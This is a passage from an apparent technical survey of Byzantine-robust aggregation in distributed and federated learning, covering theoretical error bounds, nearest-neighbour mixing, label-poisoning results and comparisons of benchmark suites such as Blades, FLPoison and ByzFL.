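f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The limit is 1/2 for B² = 0, 1/3 for B² = 1, 1/4 for B² = 2 and 1/10 for B² = 8.

An example with ten workers, three of them Byzantine, shows why. Suppose three workers have steep losses with a minimum at a distant point z, three have equally steep losses with a minimum at 0, and four have almost flat losses. Either steep group may be the Byzantine one. The four flat workers are honest in both cases, but they hardly affect where the honest minimum lies. The server is in effect choosing between two groups of three, although 70% of the workers are honest. As the flat losses become flatter, the attackers can put z as far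 away as they like. Here B² is 4/3, so 1/(2 + B²) is exactly 30%, the share of workers that are Byzantine.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues saw something similar in practice. They trained a logistic regression on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of one digit, and one to nine attackers who reversed their gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, all combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. That threshold would match B² = 2, although they could only estimate B roughly, and a different rule might have tolerated more attackers.

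For convex losses, the condition provably always holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss and μ measures how sharply the overall loss curves. If L is a hundred times μ, then B² is 199 and the theory guarantees protection only when at most about 0.5% of workers are attackers. The true B² may be much smaller.

### Tighter limits in 2026

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extended this analysis to noisy gradients. Let κ be the rule's robustness coefficient, the measure used earlier for Multi-Krum. With worker momentum, the average squared gradient falls to order

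κG²/(1 − κB²)

and without momentum there is a similar term with σ² in place of G². Ruan and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, so a guarantee that relies only on κ can't be better than this. The best possible κ is f/(n − 2f). With that value and B² = 2, the remaining error for a hundred workers is about 0.17G² with ten attackers and G² with 20, and it has no limit with 25.

Changing the optimiser doesn't remove the error either. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) analyses training in which the server scales each update to a fixed length and the loss's curvature can vary with the parameters. Training still stops improving at a level set by κ and the heterogeneity.

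In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied where G and B come from in linear regression. They found that B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh samples each worker uses per round, so large enough batches make κB² < 1 for any fixed κ. But they assume that every worker's inputs have the same covariance, which gives every worker's loss the same curvature. This excludes the steep and flat losses that made B² large. The error caused by workers having different true parameters remains, however many samples they use.

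A more promising approach is to stop training a single model for all workers. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), each worker has its own final layer, which it fits to its own data and never sends to the server. The workers share only the earlier layers, which turn an input into a list of features. Each worker sends the momentum of its gradient for these shared layers, and the server uses a robust rule to combine the momentums.

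If the same features suit every worker, the honest gradients for the shared layers agree at the right solution, even when the final layers are very different. The error bound then has no permanent heterogeneity term, and its remaining terms shrink with more rounds or more samples per worker. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to a single shared model. In the ten-worker example, the tenth worker would keep its own answer.

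The guarantee requires that the shared features exist, that κ is small enough, and that each worker fits its final layer exactly in every round. These conditions may be hard to meet, and several of the assumptions hold only near the true solution. Toso and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and a dataset of school exam scores.

### When averaging is the better rule

These limits apply to attackers who can send any vector, but some attackers can only corrupt their data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, by Peng, Li and colleagues, gives the example of an organisation that trains a spam filter on its users' email. A malicious user can mark spam as harmless, but the software still computes the gradient correctly.

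For softmax regression, a simple classifier, Peng and colleagues prove that the distance A between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average has an upper bound that depends on the images but not on how many labels are wrong. Let ξ be the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and that average. Plain averaging has a permanent error of order δ²A², and no algorithm that treats all workers alike can do better than order δ² min(A², ξ²).

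When each honest worker holds a single class, A and ξ are about equal, so the error of averaging is within a constant factor of the best possible. The errors are δξ² for centred clipping and δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean. If 40% of workers are poisoned, the errors, ignoring constant factors, are 0.16ξ² for averaging, 0.4ξ² for clipping and 4ξ² for the trimmed mean. The robust rules do worse because honest workers are as unusual as poisoned ones, so limiting outliers loses real information.

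The factor δ² is consistent with the earlier lower bound of order δζ² because ξ is a maximum, while ζ² is an average. If only a fraction δ of the honest workers are unusual, ξ² is about ζ²/δ, so the two bounds agree.

In the experiments, one worker in ten had wrong labels. When all workers had similar data, averaging was clearly less accurate than the robust rules for softmax regression on MNIST. When each worker held one class, averaging did best on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the trimmed mean failed for neural networks. No rule reached the accuracy achieved without an attack, which is expected because the poisoned worker was the only one with images of its class.

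Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when workers' data differ enough or the poisoning is mild. An operator who follows this advice has to be sure that participants can't tamper with the training software. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the argument to networks without a server, where robust rules also don't consistently beat a weighted mean.

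## One measure of robustness for all rules, and nearest-neighbour mixing

Most of the popular aggregation rules had published proofs by 2021, but these were little help in choosing a rule because each made different assumptions. Krum's convergence theorem requires the noise to vanish wherever the gradient does. The theorem for the trimmed mean requires extreme partial derivatives to be exponentially rare, and the one for SafeguardSGD requires every honest gradient to lie within a fixed distance of its expected value. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, wrote that the field "arguably rests on fragile foundations". They replaced the separate proofs with a single convergence theorem that covers every rule with a certain property, which can be checked without knowing the model or the data.

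### Three definitions of a robust rule

Let F be the rule's output and x̄ the average of the honest vectors. Three definitions bound the error F − x̄ in terms of the spread of the honest vectors, but they measure spread differently.

| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Agnostic robust aggregator | E‖F − x̄‖² ≤ c·δ·ρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors |
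| Resilient averaging | ‖F − x̄‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two honest vectors) |
| (f, κ)-robustness | ‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest vectors) |

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed the agnostic robust aggregator, which must meet the bound in their theorem on worker momentum. It is "agnostic" because it must do so without taking ρ as an input. Farhadkhani and colleagues proposed resilient averaging, and a year later Allouah and colleagues proposed (f, κ)-robustness in *Fixing by Mixing*.

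Resilient averaging and (f, κ)-robustness involve no probabilities. Their inequalities must hold for any n vectors and for every group of n − f of them, since the server can't identify which group is honest. If n − f vectors are identical, the right-hand side is zero for that group, so the rule must return their common value, as a majority vote would.

Some published rules fail even this test, including comparative gradient elimination, which discards the longest vectors. If all honest workers send g and the attackers send −0.9g, the attackers' vectors are shorter, so the rule keeps them and discards honest ones. Centred clipping satisfies resilient averaging only approximately at best, because its output depends on the clipping radius and the reference point.

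Farhadkhani and colleagues tested whether the property matters in practice, with five attackers among 15 workers on MNIST and five among 25 on CIFAR-10. With a momentum setting of β = 0.99, the resilient averaging rules were nearly as accurate under all four attacks as training without attackers. Without momentum, attackers could still spoil training. Comparative gradient elimination did badly on CIFAR-10 with or without momentum. Centred clipping with β = 0.99 withstood the attack from *A Little Is Enough* but did much worse under flipped labels, although it could do well with other momentum settings.

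A single unusual honest worker can make the resilient averaging bound very loose. Suppose there are ten attackers and 90 honest workers, of whom 89 send 0 and one sends 90. The largest distance between honest vectors is 90, but their variance is 89, which is a standard deviation of only about 9.4. The geometric median has λ ≈ 2.0 and κ ≈ 5.1, so resilient averaging bounds its error at about 180, while (f, κ)-robustness bounds it at about 21.

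Proofs based on the largest distance also gave the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median a λ that grows with the number of parameters or workers, whereas their κ depends only on the Byzantine fraction. A bound on κ implies bounds on the other two measures, with λ = √(κ/2) and c = κn/(2f).

### How κ enters the final error

Suppose the loss Q has curvature at most L and the server takes steps of size 1/L. One step then changes the loss by at most

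(‖F − ∇Q‖² − ‖∇Q‖²) / 2L

so the loss falls whenever the rule's error is shorter than the true gradient. If workers compute gradients on all their data, the variance of the honest vectors is at most ζ² and the squared error at most κζ². Training therefore makes progress until the squared gradient is about that small. Allouah and colleagues prove that after T rounds

‖∇Q‖² ≤ 4κζ² + 4L(Q₀ − Q*)/T

where Q₀ is the starting loss and Q* its lowest possible value. The bound applies to the model from the round in which the aggregated vector was shortest, since the server can't see the true gradient.

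With a hundred workers, ten of them Byzantine, the bounds on κ are 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for both medians and 6.75 for Krum. (This version of Krum counts one more neighbour than the original, so it can tolerate any f below n/2.) These bounds imply that the permanent part of the error is at most 3.4ζ² for the trimmed mean and 27ζ² for Krum.

None of these bounds contains d, although the geometric median's error in the earlier example grew like √d. The variance hides this growth because it sums the noise across all parameters. In that example, the attackers moved the median by 112 when the variance was a million, so the squared error was only about 1% of the variance. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) also points out that the definition hides this dependence on d. A low κ is therefore no evidence that a rule handles high dimensions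 as well as spectral filtering does.

### Why κ cannot be below f/(n − 2f)

Two of ten workers may be Byzantine, and eight send 0 while two send 1. If the eight that sent 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0 to keep κ finite. But the honest workers could instead be the two that sent 1 and six of those that sent 0. Their average is 0.25 and their variance is 0.1875, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, which is a third of the variance, and κ must be at least 1/3.

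The same argument gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f) in general. With 100 workers, this lower bound is 0.01 for one attacker, 0.125 for ten and 24.5 for 49. When f is well below n/2, a rule whose κ is within a constant factor of the bound has a final error of order δζ², which no algorithm can improve on in general.

The trimmed mean achieves this order, but Krum and the medians do not, because one attacker can break a tie. Suppose 500 honest workers send +1, 500 send −1, and one attacker sends +1. Krum and both medians return +1, while the honest workers' average is 0 and their variance is 1. Each of these rules therefore has a κ of at least 1, about a thousand times the lower bound.

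### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* adds a step before the aggregation rule that brings κ down to the right order:

1. For each received vector, the server finds the n − f vectors nearest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. It replaces the vector with the average of those n − f.
3. It applies the robust rule to the n new vectors.

In the earlier comparison of medians, five honest vectors averaged (4, 2.6) and one attacker sent (28, 11). With f = 1, mixing replaces each vector with the average of its five nearest vectors, including itself. For each honest vector, these are the five honest ones, so all five become (4, 2.6). The attacker's vector becomes (9.4, 4.4). Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians then all return (4, 2.6).

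Mixing also helps when the honest workers disagree. If 13 of 25 honest workers send +1, the other 12 send −1, and f = 5, mixing replaces each +1 with the average of the 20 values nearest to it. These are all 13 +1s and seven −1s, which average 0.3. Each −1 likewise becomes −0.2. The median falls from 1 to 0.3, closer to the true average of 0.04.

An earlier method for networks without a server had each machine average the vectors nearest to its own, because it can trust its own vector. A server has no vector it can trust, so it replaces every vector it receives with an average of that vector's nearest neighbours, and relies on the robust rule to handle the f averages centred on attackers' vectors.

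### Why mixing lowers κ

For an honest worker i, the n − f vectors nearest to xᵢ and the n − f honest vectors are groups of the same size, so each has at most f vectors that the other lacks. Any Byzantine vectors among the nearest are at least as close to xᵢ as the honest vectors left out. Allouah and colleagues show that the squared distance between i's mixture and the honest average is therefore at most 4f/(n − f) times the average squared distance from xᵢ to the honest vectors.

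Averaged over all honest workers, this becomes 8f/(n − f) times the original variance. That figure covers both the spread of the honest mixtures and any shift in their average. Applying a rule with coefficient κ to the mixtures gives a combined coefficient of at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

If κ is bounded by a constant, κ′ is of order f/n, as the floor requires. The actual numbers are less impressive. These are the bounds for a hundred workers:

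| Rule | f = 1, alone | f = 1, with mixing | f = 10, alone | f = 10, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.1 | 0.57 | 6.75 | 6.9 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 4.1 | 0.41 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| Floor for any rule | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Mixing lowers the bounds for Krum and the medians about tenfold with one attacker, but slightly raises them with ten. It makes the trimmed mean's bound worse in both cases. The bounds thus improve only when attackers are rare, but mixing did much better than they suggest in experiments with nearly a quarter of the workers Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the difference for the trimmed mean.

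### Mixing compared with bucketing

Bucketing depends on its random shuffle, because for any particular shuffle there are inputs that fill each bucket with identical vectors, leaving the bucket averages as far apart as the original vectors. Mixing is deterministic, and its bound holds in every round. At most f of the n mixtures still come from attackers.

*Fixing by Mixing* argues that attackers have their best opportunity in rounds with an unlucky shuffle. That may overstate the problem, because attackers can't choose the shuffle and training lasts many rounds. But the paper also measured the rule's error relative to the honest spread in each round on CIFAR-10, and that error was consistently lower with mixing than with bucketing.

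Mixing takes computation of order n²d, like Krum, and needs an estimate of f. With a hundred workers, this is a hundred times nd, the order of a coordinate-wise median, but it still grows only linearly with the number of parameters, d. The server could save time by using approximate nearest-neighbour searches.

The main MNIST experiment had 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. The workers held very different data and used momentum. There were five attacks: the two from 2019 (with tuned strength), reversed gradients, flipped labels and the mimic attack. The table shows each method's accuracy under the attack that harmed it most. Without attackers, averaging reached 98.0%.

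| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

These figures are the highest accuracy at any point in 800 steps, so the final models may have been worse. Mixing wasn't best in every test. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. With the geometric median, bucketing also did better than mixing under three of the other attacks. None of the attacks was designed to target the mixing step.

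The setup put bucketing at a disadvantage. Buckets of two turn 17 vectors into nine, and attackers can corrupt four of those. The trimmed mean must then drop four values at each end, which leaves only the median. This is why the trimmed mean and median rules have identical results with bucketing.

With only two attackers on CIFAR-10, bucketing with either the geometric or the coordinate-wise median still ended near 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. But the trimmed mean was again identical to the median, so the buckets must have held at least three vectors, while He and colleagues used two in their main tests.

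### The smallest valid κ

If a rule is (f, κ)-robust for κ = 5, it is also (f, κ)-robust for κ = 50, so a published value may say more about the proof than about the rule. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define κ* as the largest value that

‖F − x̄‖² / (variance of the honest vectors)

can take over all possible inputs and all possible honest groups. Each rule has exactly one κ*, and any single example gives a lower bound on it. Upper bounds require a proof for all inputs.

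For ten workers with f = 2, the bounds are:

| Rule | Lower bound on κ* | Upper bound on κ* |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | none |
| Krum | 1 | 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging eight vectors | 1.33 | 4.4 |

Krum's lower bound comes from an example in which four workers send 1 and six send 0. Krum returns 0, but if two of the workers sending 0 are Byzantine, the honest average is 0.5, and the honest variance and the squared error are both 0.25. Multi-Krum's lower bound comes from the earlier example in which the rule kept two attackers just below 1 and discarded two honest workers at −1. In that example, the squared error approaches 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875.

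The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them which rule is more robust for this cluster. Bareilles and colleagues write that Multi-Krum's bounds are never worse than Krum's, but this is true only of the upper bounds. When attackers are rare, Multi-Krum's upper bound equals Krum's until the rule averages about 17% of the vectors, then falls. The paper leaves κ* for the medians and the trimmed mean as an open problem.

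### Three proofs for Multi-Krum

Despite the claim of Bareilles and colleagues to the first proof, two earlier papers had proved Multi-Krum robust in other senses.

*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a software framework for robust training, proves that Multi-Krum is (α, f)-resilient when it averages at most n − f − 2 vectors. The proof makes the same assumptions as Krum's theorem. The idea is that every selected vector points, on average, into a cone around the true gradient, and an average of vectors in a cone stays in the cone. One step assumes that the worst of the selected vectors has the lowest score of all, which is true only for Krum's single winner. The gap looks repairable with a larger constant, because at least two honest workers always remain unselected and their scores are no lower than those of the selected vectors.

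Farhadkhani and colleagues make no assumption about the honest vectors. They prove that Multi-Krum, when it averages n − f vectors, satisfies resilient averaging with

λ = (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))) · f/(n − f)

No rule can have a λ below f/(n − f), so this λ is within a small factor of the best possible when f is well below n/2. For a hundred workers, ten of them attackers, λ is 0.23 and the lower bound is 0.11.

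The 2026 proof also covers arbitrary vectors, but bounds the error relative to the variance. It is the first to state such a bound, though the 2022 result already implies one. If two honest vectors are a distance D apart, the variance of the n − f honest vectors is at least D²/(2(n − f)), so κ* is at most 2(n − f)λ². The table compares this implied bound with the newer one.

| Workers and attackers | κ* bound implied by the 2022 proof | κ* bound from the 2026 proof |
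|---|---|---|
| n = 10, f = 2 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| n = 100, f = 10 | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| n = 100, f = 1 | 0.08 | 1.3 |

The 2026 proof clearly improves on the older one for ten attackers among a hundred workers, but the older proof is much stronger for a single attacker. It is enough to show that Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum in that case, since Multi-Krum's κ* is at most 0.08 and Krum's is at least 0.98. This supports practitioners' preference for Multi-Krum, at least when attackers are rare.

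### A robust rule as an inexact gradient

Optimisation theory has long studied gradient descent with slightly wrong gradients. Gaucher and colleagues showed that robust training is a special case. Suppose the honest workers' gradients satisfy the two-part limit on heterogeneity, G² + B²‖∇Q‖². Multiplying both sides by κ shows that the server's output satisfies

‖F − ∇Q‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖∇Q‖²

The first term is an absolute error that remains even at the minimum, and the second is a relative error that shrinks with the gradient. Any theorem about gradients with such errors applies to robust training, without a new proof involving attackers.

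For a loss that is strongly convex, with curvature between μ and L, an existing theorem on gradient descent gives

Q(x_K) − Q* ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − κB²))ᴷ · (Q(x₀) − Q*) + κG² / (μ(1 − κB²))

after K steps of size γ ≤ 1/L. The first term vanishes as training continues. The second matches the lower bound for any algorithm up to a constant, if κ is of the right order and attackers are few enough.

The theorem requires κB² < 1, so the constant factors in κ matter. With a hundred workers, ten of them Byzantine, and B² = 2, κ must be below 0.5. The trimmed mean's bound on κ is 0.84, which is too high for any guarantee, although it has the optimal order. Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule related to centred clipping with κ = 2f/(n − 3f), which is 0.29 here and low enough.

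This view also makes faster algorithms easier to analyse. Gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, while accelerated methods need only about √(L/μ). When L/μ = 100, they need a tenth as many rounds, ignoring constants. Earlier analyses of accelerated methods either gave a larger final error or allowed a relative error of at most about μ/L. Gaucher and colleagues prove that one such method keeps the optimal final error with a relative error of up to about √(μ/L), which is 0.1 instead of 0.01 in this example.

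The accelerated method is faster than gradient descent, but its worst-case guarantee still tolerates a smaller Byzantine fraction. Ignoring constants, gradient descent tolerates a fraction of μ/L and the accelerated method (μ/L)^1.5, which are 1% and 0.1% when μ/L = 0.01.

Another of their algorithms needs fewer rounds if the server has its own loss function that closely approximates the honest workers' loss. Each update takes more computation, but the number of rounds depends on how much the curvatures of the two losses differ, not on L. All these results are for convex losses, so they don't cover neural networks.

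The inequality above does not depend on which worker sent which vector. With exact gradients, omitting this information loses at most a constant factor, which Gaucher and colleagues find somewhat surprising. With noisy gradients, the server needs this information, as the example of 600 workers with occasional odd values showed.

When gradients are noisy, the bounds of Ruan and colleagues also contain an error that shrinks over time, of order (σ² + Q₀ − Q*)/√T without momentum. Worker momentum removes the permanent noise term, κσ²/(1 − κB²), but leaves the 1/√T rate unchanged. Farhadkhani and colleagues set the momentum coefficient to β = √(1 − 24γL) to balance lower noise against the lag of old gradients, so a smaller step size γ means averaging over more past gradients.

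Earlier lower bounds depended on the Byzantine fraction and were far below the upper bounds for rules like Krum. With one attacker among a hundred workers, the lower bound on the error from noise was of order 0.01σ², while Krum's upper bound was about 6σ². The lower bounds of Ruan and colleagues depend on κ itself, so a tighter guarantee for a particular rule has to use some property of that rule other than κ.

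They also cover losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient norm is at least 2μ times the excess loss, so training can't stall at a flat point above the minimum loss. The part of the error that vanishes with training then falls like 1/T instead of 1/√T. None of this applies to a server that scores workers against its own clean dataset, because those scores use information that isn't in the n vectors.

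## How the datasets, attacks and test suites changed

Experimental results for a robust aggregation rule depend on the data, the number of workers and the attack as well as the rule itself, and researchers have changed all of these since 2017.

The table below gives the main test conditions in papers that introduced well-known rules or attacks, and in two that re-tested older ones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) examined how much harm attackers could do in a real deployment. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shared test suite.

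| Paper | Data | Model | Workers | Byzantine share | Data split | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, 2017 | spambase, MNIST | small networks | 20 | 33%, 45% | same for all | random noise, long reversed gradients |
| *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, 2018 | MNIST | logistic regression | 40 | 5% | same for all | wrong labels |
| Bulyan, 2018 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 80,000 and 1 million parameters | 39 | 23% | same for all | large error in one parameter |
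| *A Little Is Enough*, 2019 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | small networks | about 50 | 5–24% | same for all | small shift in every parameter |
| Fang and colleagues, 2019 | mainly MNIST | small networks | 100 | 20% | somewhat different | vectors optimised against each rule |
| Centred clipping, 2020 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 25 | 20%, 44% | same for all | both 2019 formulas and others |
| Bucketing, 2020 | MNIST | small network | 25 | 20% | sorted by digit | the same, plus mimic |
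| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021 | CIFAR-10, FEMNIST, shopping records | AlexNet and others | 50 for CIFAR-10 | 20% | same, or by writer | Min-Max, Min-Sum, tailored attacks |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10, FEMNIST, shopping records | VGG9, LeNet and others | 1,000–34,000 | 0.01–10% | different | wrong labels, tailored attacks |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | phone sensors, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-10 and others | 30 or 60 | 0–40% | both kinds | six, old and new |
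| Nearest-neighbour mixing, 2023 | MNIST | small network | 17 | 24% | very different | five, two with tuned strength |

Attacks became more sophisticated and experiments began to give workers different data, but most papers still used fewer than a hundred workers, of which about a fifth were Byzantine.

### From spam to language models

Researchers kept using MNIST despite objections to it. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that about 30% used only MNIST and about 40% used simplistic attacks. It describes MNIST as "intrinsically robust", so a weak defence can look good on it.

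Researchers usually create differences between workers' data by dividing an ordinary dataset unevenly. For example, He and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit. A common alternative is to draw each worker's share of a class at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how unequal the shares are. A small α gives a few workers nearly all the images of a class. Li and colleagues found that the attack from *A Little Is Enough* did much more harm on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1 than with more even splits.

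These splits change which labels a worker has, and sometimes how many examples, but two workers' pictures of a cat still come from the same collection. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that few studies cover differences in the inputs or in their quality. Datasets collected from separate people are more realistic. FEMNIST has 671,585 handwritten characters from 3,400 writers, and the phone-sensor data in Blades come from 30 volunteers who wore a phone at the waist while walking, sitting or climbing stairs.

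Even these are small compared with a phone keyboard's user base, and companies keep their real federated datasets private. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated a larger population by splitting each FEMNIST writer's data into ten unequal parts, which gave 34,000 workers with about 20 images each.

Language models were a late addition to these experiments. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in 2025. In October 2026, *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* used Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters, simulating the training on one workstation. The task was still classification, such as sorting 1.4 million questions and answers into ten topics. An attack could damage a model's ability to write text without showing up in such a test.

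### A standard set of attacks

The Krum paper tested only two attacks, random noise and large reversed gradients. Researchers added wrong labels in 2018, the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires* in 2019, and the mimic attack in 2020. In 2023, Allouah and colleagues used wrong labels, reversed gradients, mimicry and the two 2019 attacks as a standard set. The optimised attacks of Fang and colleagues and of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr are more common in work on federated learning.

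FLPoison, Zhang and colleagues' test suite, has 15 attacks. Eight send false vectors and seven poison the training data. Most of those seven plant backdoors.

The oldest attacks can still be effective. Averaged over all the defences in FLPoison, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.2% without an attack and 50.3% under random noise, the lowest for any of the eight false-vector attacks. *A Little Is Enough* lowered it only to 70.1%. The average includes several backdoor defences that were never meant to stop enormous vectors, and their failures lower it, so it doesn't show that noise defeats Krum or the median.

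### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The weak result for *A Little Is Enough* also shows a problem with fixed attack strengths. FLPoison sets the shift with the original formula, which gives about 0.16 standard deviations for 20 workers and four attackers. The published sample code for Blades uses a shift of one full standard deviation, and in Blades the attack was among the most harmful on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attackers need to tune the shift by hand.

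*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) automated this tuning. In each round, the library tries a range of strengths for both 2019 formulas and uses the strength that moves the server's output furthest from the honest average. This is a much harder test than a fixed strength, but causing the largest error in each round doesn't necessarily do the most harm over a whole run, as Xie and colleagues had argued when they introduced PoisonedFL.

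Most tests also supply the aggregation rule with the true number of attackers. In ByzFL's sample code, one variable, f, sets both the number of false vectors and the number of values that the trimmed mean drops at each end. A real operator has to guess this number, so these results show how a rule performs when that guess is correct. One of Krum's reviewers raised this problem in 2017.

A defence may also look strong only because nobody has designed an attack against it. SignGuard groups workers by the proportions of positive and negative entries in their vectors, which detects *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Max because their shifts distort those proportions. Li and colleagues reversed half the signs in the attack while keeping the proportions normal, and SignGuard failed to detect it.

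Tuning can make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is. Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose SafeguardSGD's thresholds separately for different attacks, which assumes knowledge that an operator wouldn't have. In FLPoison, the defence FoolsGold has no CIFAR-10 results because its settings caused errors, and Zhang and colleagues attribute some other defences' weak results to poorly adapted settings.

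Some failures come mostly from unstable training rather than from the aggregation rule. On Fashion-MNIST, four of the six rules in Blades failed when only 10% of workers sent random noise. Li and colleagues found that the honest workers' gradients had exploded. Training converged even with 20% attackers when they shortened long gradients or added batch normalisation, a standard way to keep values inside a network in a stable range.

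For each aggregation rule, ByzFL takes the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training under each attack, then reports the lowest of these maxima. Using the worst attack makes sense because a real attacker would choose it. Using the best round is more questionable, because a model that reaches 80% in round 300 and collapses to 10% by round 800 still scores 80% for that attack. This is fair only if the operator has clean data to identify the good model and keeps a copy of it.

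Accuracy can fluctuate a lot under attack, so measuring only the last round isn't enough. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting how stable an attack's effect is over time, along with its success and its side effects on the model's normal performance.

### Shared libraries

AGGREGATHOR provided a common framework in 2019, but it handled only training in which workers send a gradient every round, often called FedSGD. In federated learning, workers usually take several training steps on their own data and then send the total change in the model. The standard version is FedAvg. Blades and its main successors support both FedSGD and FedAvg.

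| Library | Attacks | Defences | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blades, 2022 | 6 | 6 in the main comparison | accuracy under each attack |
| FLPoison, 2025 | 15 | 17 | mostly averages over attacks |
| ByzFL, 2025 | wrong labels, reversed gradients, both 2019 formulas and tuned versions | 10 rules, 4 pre-aggregation steps | best-round accuracy under the worst attack |

ByzFL's pre-aggregation steps are bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing and two kinds of clipping. González and colleagues say that Blades can reproduce its own experiments but isn't designed for others to build on. The Blades paper, however, lists extensibility among its main design goals and shows how to add new attacks.

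The switch from FedSGD to FedAvg changed which attacks worked. On Fashion-MNIST with FedSGD, reversed gradients hardly affected any rule in the Blades benchmark, even with 30% attackers. With FedAvg, 15% attackers were enough to defeat four of the six rules, and 5% defeated divide-and-conquer (DnC), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's spectral filter. The FedAvg attacker takes twenty gradient ascent steps before sending its update, which probably produces a much more harmful vector than one reversed gradient. *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Max, by contrast, did more harm with FedSGD. The original DnC and SignGuard papers tested those rules only with FedSGD.

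Blades also tested where to apply momentum. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 20% of workers used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*.

| Rule | No momentum | Momentum at the server | Momentum at the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 73.5% | 59.9% | 85.9% |
| Clipped clustering | 73.2% | 41.5% | 83.1% |
| DnC | 68.6% | 50.0% | 83.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 66.7% | 41.3% | 81.7% |
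| Median | 27.9% | 14.3% | 52.2% |

Every rule did better with worker momentum and worse with server momentum, as El-Mhamdi, Karimireddy and their colleagues would have expected. Plain averaging did best in all three columns, as it had in the attack's original tests.

In Blades, Li and colleagues found clipped clustering, which three of them had developed, effective against most attacks. In Mouri and colleagues' later tests of XFED, it was hardly better than no defence. Li and colleagues also reported worse results for centred clipping and bucketing than for the other rules, but omitted the figures. Both methods were designed to work with momentum, which the main comparison in Blades did not use.

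FLPoison produced a more general reversal. These are average accuracies under false-vector attacks, combining FedSGD with a method similar to FedAvg, and equal data with different data:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 59.5% | 66.8% |
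| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| Krum with bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% |

Averaging beat Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the geometric median on MNIST but lost to all five on CIFAR-10. When workers held different CIFAR-10 data and used FedSGD, however, averaging again beat Krum (51.1% to 43.9%), Multi-Krum and Bulyan.

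These averages are a poor basis for choosing a rule, because they weight all attacks equally, while an attacker can choose the most harmful one. FLTrust also has the advantage of a trusted dataset.

The poor result for bucketing contradicts He and colleagues' own tests. Bucketing may have left Krum with too few vectors. For example, 20 workers in buckets of two produce only 10 vectors, and Krum's theorem then allows only three attackers.

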